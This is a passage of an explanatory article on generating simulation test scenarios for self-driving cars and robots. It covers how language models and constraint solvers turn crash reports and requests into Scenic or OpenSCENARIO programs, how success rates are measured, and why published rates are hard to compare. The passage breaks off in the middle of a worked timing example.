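# Generating test scenarios for autonomous vehicles and robots with language models and symbolic reasoning

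## Test scenarios, simulators and the problem of rare failures

In scenario-based testing, engineers put the software of a self-driving car, drone or mobile robot into a chosen situation, usually in a simulator, and judge how it performs. They rely on this method because near misses and crashes are too rare in ordinary driving to wait for. For years engineers wrote the situations by hand or took them from recordings of real traffic. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write them from plain descriptions, often in combination with older tools based on logic and arithmetic.

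The software being tested is the *system under test*. The vehicle it controls is the *ego vehicle*, or ego for short, and everything else on the road is surrounding traffic. The system's makers design it for a particular *operational design domain*, which covers certain roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. Roundabouts are outside the domain of a system designed for motorways, so mishandling one does not count as failing a test. A *scenario* describes a place, its actors and how they move over a short time, in a form that a simulator can run.

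### A cut-in, from sentence to verdict

A car cutting in on a motorway is a standard test case. GeoScenario's *Using the Model in Practice*, the manual of a simulation toolset, describes a car in a parallel lane, travelling in the same direction, that moves over and becomes the vehicle directly ahead of the ego vehicle. Engineers can discuss the hazard from this description, but a simulator cannot run it because it gives no speeds, distances or times.

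*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the field's terms for three levels of detail in a scenario. A functional scenario is described in words, a logical scenario gives ranges of values, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. In the paper's example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. The more detailed versions specify the width of the lanes, the radius of the bend and each vehicle's position along the lane, and they express "follows" as the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's.

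A logical scenario can more plainly be called a *scenario template*. For the cut-in, a template might leave four numbers open: the ego's speed (25 to 35 metres per second), the other car's speed (15 to 30 metres per second), the gap between them as the other car enters the lane (5 to 60 metres) and the time the lane change takes (2 to 6 seconds). Templates also include conditions on the road. The template in *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, from the library of the test software company Foretellix, requires at least two lanes in the same direction and starts the two cars in different lanes.

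Choosing one value from each range gives a *concrete scenario*. For example, the ego drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at 22, the gap between them is 20 metres, and the lane change takes three seconds. Because the ranges are continuous, a single template can produce any number of concrete scenarios.

The outcome of a test is still open even when every parameter in the scenario has a value. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) distinguish more clearly than older definitions do between a concrete scenario, which fixes the starting scene and the actors' settings before the run, and the complete record of where everything was at each instant, which exists only afterward. That record depends on the system under test, whose output determines whether and when the ego vehicle brakes.

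The simulator produces that record. It models the road and the vehicles and updates the model in small time steps. At each step it sends the system under test either the positions of nearby cars or synthetic camera and lidar data, receives steering and braking commands in return, and computes where everything will be at the next step. This is a closed-loop simulation, because each new input depends on the system's previous actions. Three simulators appear often in this field. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that renders streets and sensor data with a game engine. MetaDrive is less visually detailed but faster, and can rebuild recorded traffic. Gazebo simulates robots in general, including drones and wheeled machines.

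A run still needs a verdict. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows a road-vehicle safety standard in defining a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. The rule that decides between pass and fail is the *test oracle*. The simplest oracle for the cut-in fails the system if the ego touches anything. That is coarse, since a miss by twenty centimetres earns the same pass as a miss by twenty metres, so testers also record how close each run came to a crash. The most common measure is *time-to-collision*:

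time-to-collision = gap ÷ closing speed

In the concrete scenario above, the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 30 − 22 = 8 metres per second, so the cars would touch after 2.5 seconds if both held their speed. When the car ahead is as fast as the ego or faster, the gap never closes and the measure has no finite value.

The danger of a 2.5-second time-to-collision depends heavily on how soon the ego vehicle brakes. If it brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of 8² ÷ (2 × 20) = 1.6 metres per second squared to match the other car's speed before contact, which passengers would barely notice. After a one-second delay, the gap is down to 12 metres and the required deceleration rises to 2.7. After a two-second delay, the required deceleration is 8, close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) mentions both time-to-collision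 and required deceleration as stand-ins for accident risk.

No such number fully defines correct driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes an ego vehicle that harmlessly runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. An oracle that checks traffic rules fails that run, while one that checks for collisions passes it. The paper therefore estimates the probability that the minimum time-to-collision over a run in normal traffic drops below a chosen threshold, rather than trying to prove correctness. That probability is tiny for any system worth testing, and estimating it takes a lot of simulation.

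### Languages for writing scenarios

Between the engineer's sentence and the simulator stands a *scenario language*, a formal notation with fixed rules. Much of the research with language models uses Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. One Scenic program defines a whole distribution of scenes, and each execution draws one of them. With the lines that name the map and the simulator left out, a short program looks like this:

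```
ego = new Car
other = new Car at ego offset by Range(-5, 5) @ Range(7, 12),
    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=Range(18, 24))
terminate when (distance from ego to other) > 60
```

The second line places another car up to five metres to the left or right of the ego and seven to twelve metres ahead. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) uses the same placement and shows four different CARLA scenes it produced. The third line draws a speed between 18 and 24 metres per second and has the car keep to its lane. The last line ends the run when the cars are more than 60 metres apart.

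The program does not yet produce a cut-in. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, about a third of the draws put the second car in the ego's lane from the start, and nothing in the script makes that car change lanes. To get a cut-in, the programmer has to attach a *behaviour*, a small routine that runs at every time step and issues driving actions. The *Dynamic Scenarios* page of Scenic's manual contains one that makes a car wait until the ego is within 15 metres before it moves off. Changing the routine so that the car changes lanes instead of moving off would give the cut-in. The appeal of this approach is that the programs are short. *Scenic* (2020) has one of about twenty lines that generates scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

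Scenic also has a `require` statement, which filters simulation runs. With `require eventually ego in intersection`, for example, Scenic discards any run in which the ego never enters the intersection and samples another. Newcomers can easily mistake `require` for a test oracle. If they used it to require that the cars never collide, Scenic would discard the runs that the test was meant to find.

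The industry's counterpart is OpenSCENARIO, a pair of separate standards from the automotive standards body ASAM. OpenSCENARIO XML, now at version 1.4.0 according to ASAM (2026), organises a scenario as a storyboard of triggers and actions, such as "change lane when the gap to the ego falls to 20 metres". This style is *imperative* because it gives each actor instructions. OpenSCENARIO DSL is *declarative*, which ASAM (2026) defines as stating constraints on what should happen and leaving open how it comes about. OpenSCENARIO's conditions include time-to-collision and time headway, which ASAM's *Triggers* lists separately. Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the following car. For the cut-in above, headway is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67 seconds, while time-to-collision is 2.5 seconds, so it matters which measure a threshold uses.

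Neurohr and colleagues point out a gap in the imperative format that affects any generator using it. Menzel's definition of a logical scenario allowed conditions between parameters, such as one car being slower than another, but practitioners did not adopt them and the XML standard never included them. A template in that format is therefore a set of independent ranges. In the cut-in template above, the ego's range starts at 25 metres per second and the other car's reaches 30, so in some draws the other car is faster and pulls away after changing lanes, which tests very little.

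ASAM warns that simulators that share a format may still produce different outcomes from the same file, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without the simulator's name.

### What it costs to wait for a failure

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean runs that a system failing at rate p would get through them at most 5% of the time:

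(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If p is one in a million, that means three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. If each run simulates thirty seconds of driving in real time, three million runs take one computer nearly three years. A large company can afford to use a hundred computers and finish in about ten days, but after any change to the software, the earlier results may no longer apply.

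Testing on real roads would take impractically long. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving and about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars some 400 years.

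Simulation makes test miles cheap, and scenario-based testing skips most of them by going straight to the dangerous moments. This selection makes it harder to estimate how often a vehicle would fail on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario over scenarios drawn as often as they occur in operation. The 3/p rule holds only for runs drawn in that way. A million deliberately dangerous cut-ins may expose many faults, but they give no failure rate for the road unless the tester weights each result by the scenario's real-world frequency.

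Zhao and colleagues work out when targeted tests are better than random ones for finding faults, as opposed to measuring failure rates. Suppose a system has one fault, which shows up in a fraction q of naturally sampled scenarios, and engineers repair it as soon as a test reveals it. After t random runs, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If each targeted run has probability d of revealing the fault, the expected failure rate after t targeted runs is q(1 − d)ᵗ, which is lower exactly when d is greater than q. If q is one in a million and d is one in a thousand, the fault has a 99% chance of remaining after 10,000 random runs, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of remaining after 10,000 targeted runs.

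Targeted testing can also do worse than random sampling. If a tester divides the runs equally among a hundred templates and the fault is in one that makes up a tenth of real driving, random sampling would have tested that template ten times as often. Zhao and colleagues also cite an older study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were of a kind that each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds only faults like these makes the system hardly any safer, even if it finds many of them.

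### Earlier ways of finding failures

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that validation before 2017 relied on test cases defined by experts. Hand-written templates are still in use because people can read them, trace them to a requirement and agree on them with a regulator. One car maker, for example, used OpenSCENARIO to write templates for an automated lane-keeping system from the text of UN Regulation 157. To choose parameter values, engineers typically divide each range into classes, test the boundaries and combine the results. But experts write templates slowly, and they only cover dangers they have already thought of.

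Testers who use recorded traffic do not have to imagine the scenarios themselves. Real drivers performed every manoeuvre, so the motion is plausible, and a large dataset contains thousands of ordinary cut-ins with their natural spread of speeds and gaps. However, it contains very few crashes. Zhou and colleagues borrow the phrase "curse of rarity" to describe how the events testers most want are the rarest in the data. A recording also becomes unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from it. If the system under test brakes where the original driver did not, the replayed cars behind it do not react.

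Automatic search looks for failures directly. A genetic algorithm treats each concrete scenario as a list of numbers. It runs a first batch of, say, fifty cut-ins, scores each by its minimum time-to-collision, keeps the most dangerous, mixes and slightly alters their numbers to make a new batch, and repeats. Fuzzing, which comes from software security, starts with a few seed scenarios and mutates them at random, keeping any mutant that causes new behaviour or a worse score. Both methods are good at finding a crash quickly and need no access to the internals of the system under test, but they don't give a failure rate because they deliberately concentrate their runs on dangerous scenarios.

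Statistical search methods also estimate how often failures occur. Plain random sampling is impractical for this because estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred million runs. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often than they naturally occur, then multiplies each failure by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability in the test. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied an adaptive version, which learns where the failures are as it runs, to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving software. *Subset simulation* approaches the rare event in stages. If one run in ten falls below a first time-to-collision threshold, one in ten of those falls below a stricter one, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million. With a thousand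 runs per stage, reaching it takes about six thousand runs in total.

Practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research with people from industry, reported that their companies already use methods like these. They complained about the number of dimensions. With ten values per parameter, four parameters give 10,000 combinations and ten parameters give ten billion.

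The template itself sets a harder limit. A search over the four numbers of the cut-in can find the worst cut-in they describe, but it will never find a cut-in by a van that hides a stopped car, or one during which a motorcycle passes between the lanes, because the template has no parameters for those actors and events. Testing such cases requires a new template, which until recently an engineer had to write.

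### What language models and symbolic tools each add

A language model can write the new template, as a structured description or a program, from a crash report, a paragraph of traffic law or a request for a more dangerous cut-in. It draws on broad general knowledge of what happens on roads. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published systems by how much of the work the model does. In some, the model only turns a user's request into structured data or reads crash reports and driving logs. In others, it writes an intermediate format, a standard file such as OpenSCENARIO, or a complete executable scenario. The survey also covers the earlier step of listing hazards. A Qualcomm case study on automatic emergency braking found 20% more hazardous scenarios with a language model than with manual methods, though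 this count does not show how many of the extra scenarios matter.

A language model can write a program that compiles but is still wrong in ways that are hard to see. Suppose the request is for a car travelling at 25 metres per second to cut in 20 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second, with two seconds to collision. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is four seconds and the request contradicts itself. A strong current model would probably notice this contradiction, but its own checking is less reliable when the scenario has six vehicles, a curved road and forty conditions. The error may become apparent only when the intended danger never develops in simulation.

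A *symbolic* tool, which applies explicit rules, is suited to this task. One such tool, a *constraint solver*, takes the conditions as equations and inequalities and either finds values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. In the example, it would reject the request, or return 20 metres per second if the other car's speed were left open. The solver cannot suggest what might go wrong on a motorway. It also cannot check whether the conditions match what the engineer meant, so it would not catch an error that came from misreading a crash report.

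A *neurosymbolic method* combines a neural network, such as a language model, with explicit rules, logic or a solver. In a typical system from the survey, by Guo and colleagues, the language model converts a written accident report into a structured record, and a constraint solver uses the record to compute the vehicles' waypoints. In other systems, the symbolic part is a logical formula that steers a traffic model or a checker that rejects impossible scenes.

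A full pipeline starts from a sentence, a report or a recording that describes a scenario. The language model turns this description into a template in a scenario language. A solver or a sampler fills in the numbers, and a check removes scenarios that are physically impossible or in which no driver could have avoided a crash. Usually too many remain to simulate them all, so a selection step picks which to run. The simulator runs them against the system under test, and the oracle passes or fails each one. Many pipelines then use the results to generate new scenarios, for example by taking a cut-in where the ego vehicle barely avoided a crash and making it more dangerous. This feedback makes the testing process a closed loop, in addition to the closed loop between the software and the simulator within each run.

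## Turning written descriptions into runnable scenarios

Most published systems follow the same steps. They start with a crash report, a traffic rule, a vehicle regulation or an engineer's request. A language model extracts the facts into a structured record. The system then looks up code for similar situations and produces a scenario-language program, which a compiler checks and a simulator runs. The language model writes more of the program in some systems than in others, and studies differ on which steps a scenario must complete to count as a success.

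### One crash, step by step

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) illustrates its method with a crash from CIREN, a US government database of detailed crash investigations. A Volkswagen New Beetle was driving west on a two-lane road on a cloudy day. The driver of an oncoming Chevrolet fell asleep and drifted across the centre line, and the cars collided head-on.

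The investigators left a written summary and a sketch. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reads both along with the relevant traffic rules, and fills in a record of the environment, the road, the actors and the test oracle. A grammar limits what each field may contain. The weather comes from a short list that includes "not mentioned", and an actor's position is a relation to something else, never a pair of coordinates. With the Beetle as the ego vehicle, the record would read roughly like this:

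```
environment:  cloudy, daytime
road:         straight, two lanes, broken centre line
ego vehicle:  car, go forward
other car:    car, in front of ego, opposite direction, drifts left
oracle:       section of the California Vehicle Code, with a description
```

A second prompt has the same model check every field against the summary and the sketch and correct any that don't fit. Restricting the choices limits the details the model can invent, but it also makes unusual events awkward to express. The grammar's sample behaviours are going forward, turning left and standing still. The prompt lets the model add a new behaviour if none of these fits, which may well be necessary to describe a sleeping driver drifting across the road.

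A converter, which is ordinary software, then turns "cloudy" and "daytime" into a weather preset of the CARLA simulator, picks a map with the right type of road and inserts everything into a prepared Scenic template. When the report omits a detail, the converter uses a default. It sets an unknown speed to 10 metres per second, which the template can widen to a range of 8 to 12. The summary of the Beetle crash mentions no speeds, so with these defaults the two cars would each be travelling at about 36 km/h as they approached each other. That seems slow for a crash after which a helicopter took the Beetle's driver to a trauma centre. The program would still run without an error message and show a head-on collision on the right kind of road.

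This pipeline needs no code examples because the template already contains the code. Examples matter a great deal when the language model writes the program, because Scenic is a rarely used language and models are trained on little of it. *ScenicNL* (2024), an early system for turning police crash reports into Scenic programs, found that common prompting techniques could not produce working code.

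The usual remedy is *retrieval*, which adds code from similar scenarios to the prompt. The system stores descriptions together with their programs and converts each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new request, it finds the closest matches, typically three, and puts their code into the prompt. Bauerfeind and colleagues tested this in 2025 with NL2Scenic, their collection of 146 descriptions paired with Scenic programs. They set aside 30 pairs for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote no programs that compiled when given only the description. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the number to 11 of 30, and choosing the three closest examples raised it to 20.

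### Assembling snippets

The most cautious designs don't let the language model write the code. In TARGET (2023), the model reads a traffic rule and fills in a structured scenario. Dictionary lookups and a map search for a suitable route then produce the script. ChatScene (2024) splits a description into behaviours, road geometry and starting positions, retrieves a stored Scenic snippet for each and joins the snippets.

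*Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) does the same with fragments of OpenSCENARIO. The system runs the language model's extraction ten times and keeps the majority answer. It then fills in the scenario file in a fixed order, starting with weather and road layout, so that each choice has to agree with the earlier ones. It represents a compound manoeuvre such as overtaking as a sequence of stored actions: change lanes, accelerate, change lanes again and continue.

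The snippets are already written and tested, but the library limits what the system can express. Many of *Text2Scenario*'s unreadable files arose because the language model had chosen an element that had no snippet. The lookup also fails if the model writes "straight forward" where the library has "go forward", so the system needs an extra prompt to align the vocabulary.

Cai and colleagues generated 368 CARLA scenarios from 92 texts drawn from US pre-crash descriptions, a Chinese test protocol and their own experts. With GPT-4, 87.31% of the files executed, compared with 20.21% for GPT-3.5 and 5.47% for the open model Yi-34B. Four human testing engineers came close to 100%, but they could revise and debug without a time limit, while the system could not test its output and try again. The engineers averaged more than ten minutes per scenario, compared with about 55 seconds for the system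 with GPT-4. The journal version, *Text2Scenario*, appeared in February 2026, but the models it tested are much older, and the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

In the same experiment, GPT-4 extracted 92% of the fields correctly on average and Yi-34B extracted 88%, yet Yi-34B's files almost never ran. A scenario has 17 fields, and a mistake in one can be enough to make it unusable. If GPT-4's errors in the different fields were independent, it would get all 17 right only about 22% of the time. Errors probably cluster in the harder texts, so the real share should be higher, but it must be well below 92%. GPT-4 also made many of its errors in the fields that matter most, those describing what other road users do. It was right 74% of the time about whether they speed up, slow down or yield, and 77% of the time about whether they change lanes, compared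 with 99% for the type of weather.

### Writing the whole program, or one part at a time

A language model that writes the entire program isn't limited to the contents of a library, but an error on any line can stop the program from running. If a model gets each line right 99% of the time, a forty-line program is error-free only about two-thirds of the time.

*ScenicNL* generates Scenic programs using a chain of prompts, a filter that blocks invalid syntax as the model writes, and compiler error messages that the model uses to revise its code. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite a figure of 90% correct syntax for it on Californian reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. *ScenicRules* (2026) does without most of these steps for a similar task. Its prompt gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash an outline of a Scenic program and a few examples, and the model writes each program in about 30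 seconds. Newer models seem to need less support, but a person typically still has to make minor repairs.

The NL2Scenic framework also generates the whole Scenic program at once. Its best setup added reasoning steps and Scenic documentation to the retrieved examples. With GPT-4o, 86.67% of the 30 test programs compiled and 70% produced a simulation in CARLA.

Dividing the program into parts makes each task smaller, but the parts then have to fit together. Talk2Traffic, a 2025 system that also accepts speech and sketches, generates the parts independently, then uses a language model to join them. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that parts that are valid separately can still be incompatible, for example when one defines a lane under one name and another refers to it by a different name.

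Chat2Scenic writes the parts of a scenario in order of dependence and shows the language model all the code written so far. For a cut-in, it would first set the map, the weather and the car models, then define a road with two lanes in the same direction and the starting points of both cars. It would write the ego vehicle's behaviour next, followed by the other car's, which can refer to the lanes and the ego vehicle by the names already defined. The starting conditions and the rule for ending the run come last. For each part, the system retrieves the three most similar snippets of the same type, which the language model uses as examples but does not have to copy. Before the system writes any code, the user can correct its reading of the request in a chat window.

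### Chat2Scenic's results on 123 descriptions

In a study published in July 2026, Gao and colleagues collected 123 descriptions: 24 from the CARLA Leaderboard (a public benchmark for driving software), 47 from US crash and pre-crash data, and 52 from United Nations regulations on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver assistance. Regulatory text is harder to translate than the one-sentence requests in many earlier tests. The study counts a program as a "compilation success" only if it executes in CARLA, a stricter standard than the term suggests.

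With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, the result depended heavily on what the prompt contained:

| Contents of the prompt | Programs that ran in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% |
| Fixed examples only | 4.06% |
| Rules of the Scenic language only | 12.20% |
| Language rules and fixed examples | 47.15% |
| The same, plus retrieved code | 60.10% |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning | 76.42% |
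| The same, plus retrieved documentation | 56.90% |

The language rules and the examples each achieve little alone, but together they get almost half of the programs to run, probably because the rules list the constructs that exist and the examples show how to combine them. Adding documentation at the end reduces the number of working programs by 24. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that manuals explain concepts but give little practical guidance for writing code. With the longer prompts, the average time per scenario also rose from 222 to 563 seconds. The 76.42% figure is probably somewhat higher than the same design would reach on new descriptions, because the study compared twelve prompt designs on the same 123 descriptions and reported the best of them.

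For the programs that ran, human evaluation compared the simulation with the description layer by layer: road, signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects, and weather and time of day. The average match was 76.12%. Overall accuracy is the product of the two figures:

overall accuracy = share that ran × average match = 0.7642 × 0.7612 = 0.5817, or 58.17%

The match score gives partial credit, so the overall figure of 58% is not the share of scenarios that were correct. A program with the right road and weather but the wrong traffic would earn two-thirds of the marks if only those three layers applied. Chat2Scenic scored 96% on weather and time of day and 90.65% on roads, but only 58.16% on moving objects. Applying the same formula to moving objects alone gives 0.7642 × 0.5816, or about 44%. This figure is arguably more relevant, because the danger in a test scenario usually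 comes from what other road users do.

The choice of language model mattered as much as the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, nominally the stronger model, reached 60.16%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 14.63% at best. Five open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card, scored between 0% and 1.62%, or at most two programs out of 123. Gao and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to the models' size and the difficulty of following such long prompts. The prompt design may also favour Gemini 3 Flash, since the study selected the design based on results with that model.

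The study also re-tested two rivals with Gemini 3 Flash on the same descriptions. ChatScene got 30.08% of its programs to run, and NL2Scenic 16.26%, but their overall accuracy was almost identical, at 11.03% and 10.86%. ChatScene's assembled programs had only a 36.68% match with the description, and only 7.52% for moving objects, while the NL2Scenic programs that ran had a 66.77% match. ChatScene is much faster than Chat2Scenic, taking ten seconds per scenario against 222. Developers who test rivals on their own benchmark tend to come out ahead, so Chat2Scenic's exact margin should be treated with some caution, but a gap this wide probably does not come from the choice of test alone.

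### Three failures that one success rate can hide

Some programs do not compile, for example because the language model invented a keyword or used a construct from an older version of Scenic. This failure is the easiest to handle because the compiler reports the error, and the system can send the message back to the model for another attempt.

Other programs compile but produce no simulation, sometimes because their conditions are too strict. If only one random draw in 10,000 satisfies a program's conditions and Scenic stops after 2,000 draws, the program will fail about 82% of the time. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) describes such failures; half of its 16 scenarios succeeded. Programs can also fail because of the map, for example when it has no junction of the requested shape. In *Text2Scenario*, typical run-time errors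 came from values that were each legitimate but subtly contradicted one another.

Alex Tianyi Xu's 2025 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Automating Real-to-Sim Traffic Scene Generation with Large Language Models*, gives the clearest measurement of this gap. Xu recreated recorded crashes in CARLA and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, to write Scenic. As Bauerfeind and colleagues quote the thesis, 99.9% of that model's programs compiled, but only 58.7% yielded a valid simulation. Nearly all the rest had correct syntax but described scenes that the simulator could not set up. Letting a model debug its own code and replacing unsuitable maps raised the share of programs that yielded a simulation by only about two percentage points.

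The hardest failure to detect is a simulation that runs smoothly but doesn't match its description. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a car cuts in from a lane of stationary traffic that hides it until the last moment. The language model sometimes produced a single vehicle instead of the queue the text implied. The 2023 dialogue study found that its system struggled with details such as the direction in which cars and pedestrians move relative to each other. Compilers don't catch such errors. Bauerfeind and colleagues note that even a Scenic file containing only comments is syntactically correct. A person or another program has to compare the simulation with the description. Checking whether the scenario is physically possible and legally sensible is a separate task.

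### Crash reports run against Autoware

Most of these studies stop once a scenario runs. Safa and colleagues also tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. They drew 100 cases from the 2,538 in the CIREN database, but each later stage of the evaluation covered fewer of them.

Safa and colleagues checked the extraction on 50 cases against manually written records. GPT-4o mini got all of the environment and road fields right, and 97% to 98% of the actor and traffic-rule fields. The remaining errors came mainly from vague legal wording and from police sketches with ambiguous arrows. These scores are per field, so the share of reports with no errors could be noticeably lower. The researchers infer that a compact model is sufficient when the record format is strict and a validation step follows. The result supports this for extraction, where the model mostly chooses from lists,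 but not for writing code, where small models did badly in the Chat2Scenic test.

Two assessors rated the fidelity of 20 sampled reconstructions on a four-point scale from "match" to "no match". The best straight-road and intersection scenarios received "match" in more than 80% of ratings, and for T-intersections nearly 90% of ratings were "match" or "mostly match". The study reports high agreement between the assessors but gives no statistic for it.

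For the driving test, Scenic generated 2,000 random variations of each scenario, and a monitor checked each run against 11 California traffic rules. In the six scenarios with reported violation counts, the monitor recorded 13 violations, such as running red lights and crossing into the oncoming lane. One assessor also counted 13, and the other counted 11. This is good evidence that the monitor works, but weaker evidence about Autoware. In the T-intersection case, the original crash involved a brake failure, which the reconstruction reproduced by forcing the vehicle into the junction, so entering the junction was not a driving error by Autoware. The study also does not report the share of the 2,000 variations in which Autoware failed, which an engineer would need to compare two versions of the software.

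The totals in *Text2Scenario* need similar care. Cai and colleagues counted 533 violations by four driving systems over their 368 scenarios, including 67 by Autoware and 103 by Baidu's Apollo. But 178 of the 533 were timeouts, in which the vehicle did not reach its destination in time. The study attributed Apollo's surprisingly high number of timeouts to the software that connects it to CARLA, which sometimes lost the connection, so at least some of the failures came from the test setup rather than the driving systems.

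### Why the published rates do not form a ranking

Placed side by side, the headline figures look like a league table:

| System | Language model | Test material | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's thesis | Qwen2.5Coder 1.5B, fine-tuned | Recorded crashes | Program compiles | 99.9% |
| Text2Scenario | GPT-4 | 92 texts, 368 scenarios | File loads and runs without errors | 87.31% |
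| NL2Scenic | GPT-4o | 30 descriptions | Program compiles | 86.67% |
| Chat2Scenic | Gemini 3 Flash | 123 descriptions | Program executes in CARLA | 76.42% |

Chat2Scenic ranks last in the table, although it easily beat NL2Scenic on the same descriptions. If the table counted simulations, Xu's model would drop from 99.9% to 58.7% and NL2Scenic from 86.67% to 70%. The figures still would not be comparable, because NL2Scenic's count of simulations does not account for errors during the run.

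NL2Scenic's fall from 70% in its own study to 16.26% in the re-test has several possible causes. The language model changed, and in NL2Scenic's own test Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 40%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. The descriptions also changed. NL2Scenic's 30 test cases come from the same three sources as the examples it retrieves, including 29 programs that a script produced from a single template, so a retrieved example may be close to the right answer. This could also explain why 90% of the programs from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5Coder compiled in NL2Scenic's test, while almost none from models about twenty times larger compiled in Chat2Scenic's. Chance also plays a part, since with 30 cases an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate between about 52% and 83%.

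Human judgement would be a better measure, but it is expensive. Bauerfeind and colleagues asked 11 researchers from the automotive field to rate the output of five models on the 30 test cases. The raters saw a video of each successful simulation beside a reference simulation, along with both programs. GPT-4o scored highest of the five models, with 52.8 points out of 100, while the reference scenarios scored 93.8. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5Coder, which runs on a single local machine, reached 88% of GPT-4o's score. Across the five models, scenarios classed as easy earned 337 of 500 possible points and hard ones earned 120.

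The study then checked whether automatic scores could replace the raters. One candidate, *edit similarity*, counts the single-character changes needed to turn the generated program into the reference program:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer program)

When the researchers compared whole models, edit similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' ratings, while the share of programs that produced a simulation had a correlation of only 0.54. However, both figures are based on just five models. For individual programs, edit similarity had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ratings, and the best text-based score reached 0.34, which accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation. For example, changing `Range(7, 12)` to `Range(-12, -7)` in a Scenic program can move a car from ahead of the ego vehicle to behind it, but barely lowers the edit similarity.

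Bauerfeind and colleagues propose combining edit similarity with the compilation rate and recommend this combined score for a first selection among many models. The smallest of the five models still scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on it, although the experts preferred Claude. They advise against relying on automatic scores for small test sets and consider their own 30 cases too few for a reliable automatic ranking.

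## Using a constraint solver to set positions and timing

Many dangerous traffic situations depend on timing. If a car turns across the ego vehicle's path three seconds too early, the test reveals almost nothing. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint solver to calculate the speeds and distances that bring the cars together at the right moment.

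Researchers at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto published the system in May 2026. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, reads a description and a detailed road map. It then lists the vehicles, chooses a route for each and writes the conditions their motion has to meet. Z3, an open-source solver from Microsoft, finds starting positions, speeds and accelerations that meet all the conditions.

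### Motion as a set of equations

Each vehicle follows a fixed path, a smooth curve through the centres of the lanes on its route. The solver therefore only has to find each vehicle's distance along its path at each moment, rather than its position in two dimensions. A point where two paths meet is called a *conflict point*. Conditions can refer to it, for example by requiring a car to stop ten metres before it.

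The distance along the path is a piecewise polynomial in time. GPT-5 divides each vehicle's motion into pieces, such as braking, standing still and speeding up again. Within a piece, the vehicle has a constant speed or a constant acceleration:

position = position at start of piece + starting speed × time + ½ × acceleration × time²

Suppose the ego vehicle is 60 metres from a conflict point and travelling at 20 metres per second. Another car is 40 metres from the same point, travelling at 10 metres per second, and can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The tester wants them to arrive together. In the shorthand that Rong and colleagues teach GPT-5, with the ego vehicle as actor 0 and the other car as actor 1, the conditions would look roughly like this:

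```
A0x(t0) == conflict_point - 60
A0v(t0) == 20
A1x(t0) == conflict_point - 40
A1v(t0) == 10
A1a(acc) <= 3
A0x(t1) == conflict_point
A1x(t1) == conflict_point
A0(t1) == A1(t1)
```

The letters x, v and a stand for position, speed and acceleration, and t0 and t1 are the start and end of the piece. The last line makes the two cars reach the conflict point at the same time. GPT-5 later turns this shorthand into Python code that calls Z3.

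At a constant speed, the ego vehicle arrives after 60 ÷ 20 = 3 seconds. The other car has to cover its 40 metres in the same time:

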